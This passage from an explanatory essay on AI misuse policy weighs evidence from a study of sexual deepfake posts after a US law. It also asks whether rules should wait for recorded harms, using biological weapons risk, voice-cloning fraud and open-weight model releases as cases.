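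Activity on Website A had also begun to rise in March, before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to a British one, the Online Safety Act. Better software might also explain the rise. If deepfakes were becoming easier to make, deepfake posts would have risen faster than posts of other pornography even without a new law, and a forecast based on the other posts would not have predicted the difference.

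The study is therefore good evidence that sexual deepfakes didn't collapse on these sites after the vote, but much weaker evidence that the law or the closure caused the increase. It also tests only part of the law, because the data end in September 2025, eight months before the 48-hour removal rule began to apply.

No study yet seems to have shown that a law or usage policy reduced the total amount of any kind of AI misuse. Developers can show that they closed accounts, but some of the people they banned came back or switched to other models.

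Researchers can't watch every site a misuser might move to, so better evidence would have to come from possible victims. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Asking the same question every year, in places with and without a new rule, would show much more than counting posts on three websites.

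### Should a rule wait for a case?

Li and colleagues argue that priorities should depend mainly on how often a risk causes harm in practice and who suffers it. Recorded harms already have victims, and the researchers expect some of these harms to build up into worse ones, for instance to democracy. They accept that long-term planning needs some work on threats to human survival.

The best argument for their position is that experts are poor at guessing what people will do, so rules based on foresight can miss even ordinary and predictable kinds of cruelty. Weidinger's 2021 list of risks had no category for sexual images made without consent, and three years later hardly any company policy in AIR 2024 named them.

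The record of misuse also has gaps. Li and colleagues say their 499 incidents are probably not representative. Economic and environmental harms make up 18% of the risks in academic lists but only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues defend researchers' attention to these harms as forward-looking, because slow harms seldom make the news.

Biological weapons are the hardest case for a rule that waits for evidence. Public catalogues of misuse seem to contain no biological attack carried out with generative AI, but four years without such a rare event are very weak evidence of how likely it is. If the chance of an attack were 1% a year, the probability of four years without one would be 0.99⁴, or about 96%. If the chance were 0.1% a year, the probability would be 99.6%. We would therefore expect the same empty record at either level of risk. If an attack would kill a million people, however, the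 expected deaths would be 10,000 a year at the higher risk and 1,000 at the lower.

However, those percentages are invented, as are most of the figures that could replace them. The same calculation can justify banning anything if someone imagines a large enough disaster. Precautions also have immediate drawbacks, since a rule as broad as Anthropic's on biological agents can hinder vaccine research.

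The two sides disagree more about enforcing the ban than about the ban itself. A ban on helping to make biological weapons takes one sentence, and Li and colleagues' argument gives no reason to oppose it. Detecting such requests takes staff and computing power that a company could use against fraud, and it blocks some honest researchers. A fair way to divide the effort is by how much a developer could still put right after the first case. When someone uses a new tool to clone a daughter's voice, a family may lose thousands of dollars, but the developer can tighten its safeguards the following week. After the release of an engineered virus, a better rule would come too late. Biology therefore deserves strict rules before there is a case, along with a quick way for real scientists to get access. Fraud and sexual images already have more than enough documented cases to justify action.

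The argument for precaution is stronger for open models. A company that hosts its own model can start with a fairly loose rule on biology and tighten it as soon as suspicious requests arrive. Once a company publishes a model for download, it can't see those requests or withdraw the copies, so it has to decide before release what it is willing to let anyone do.
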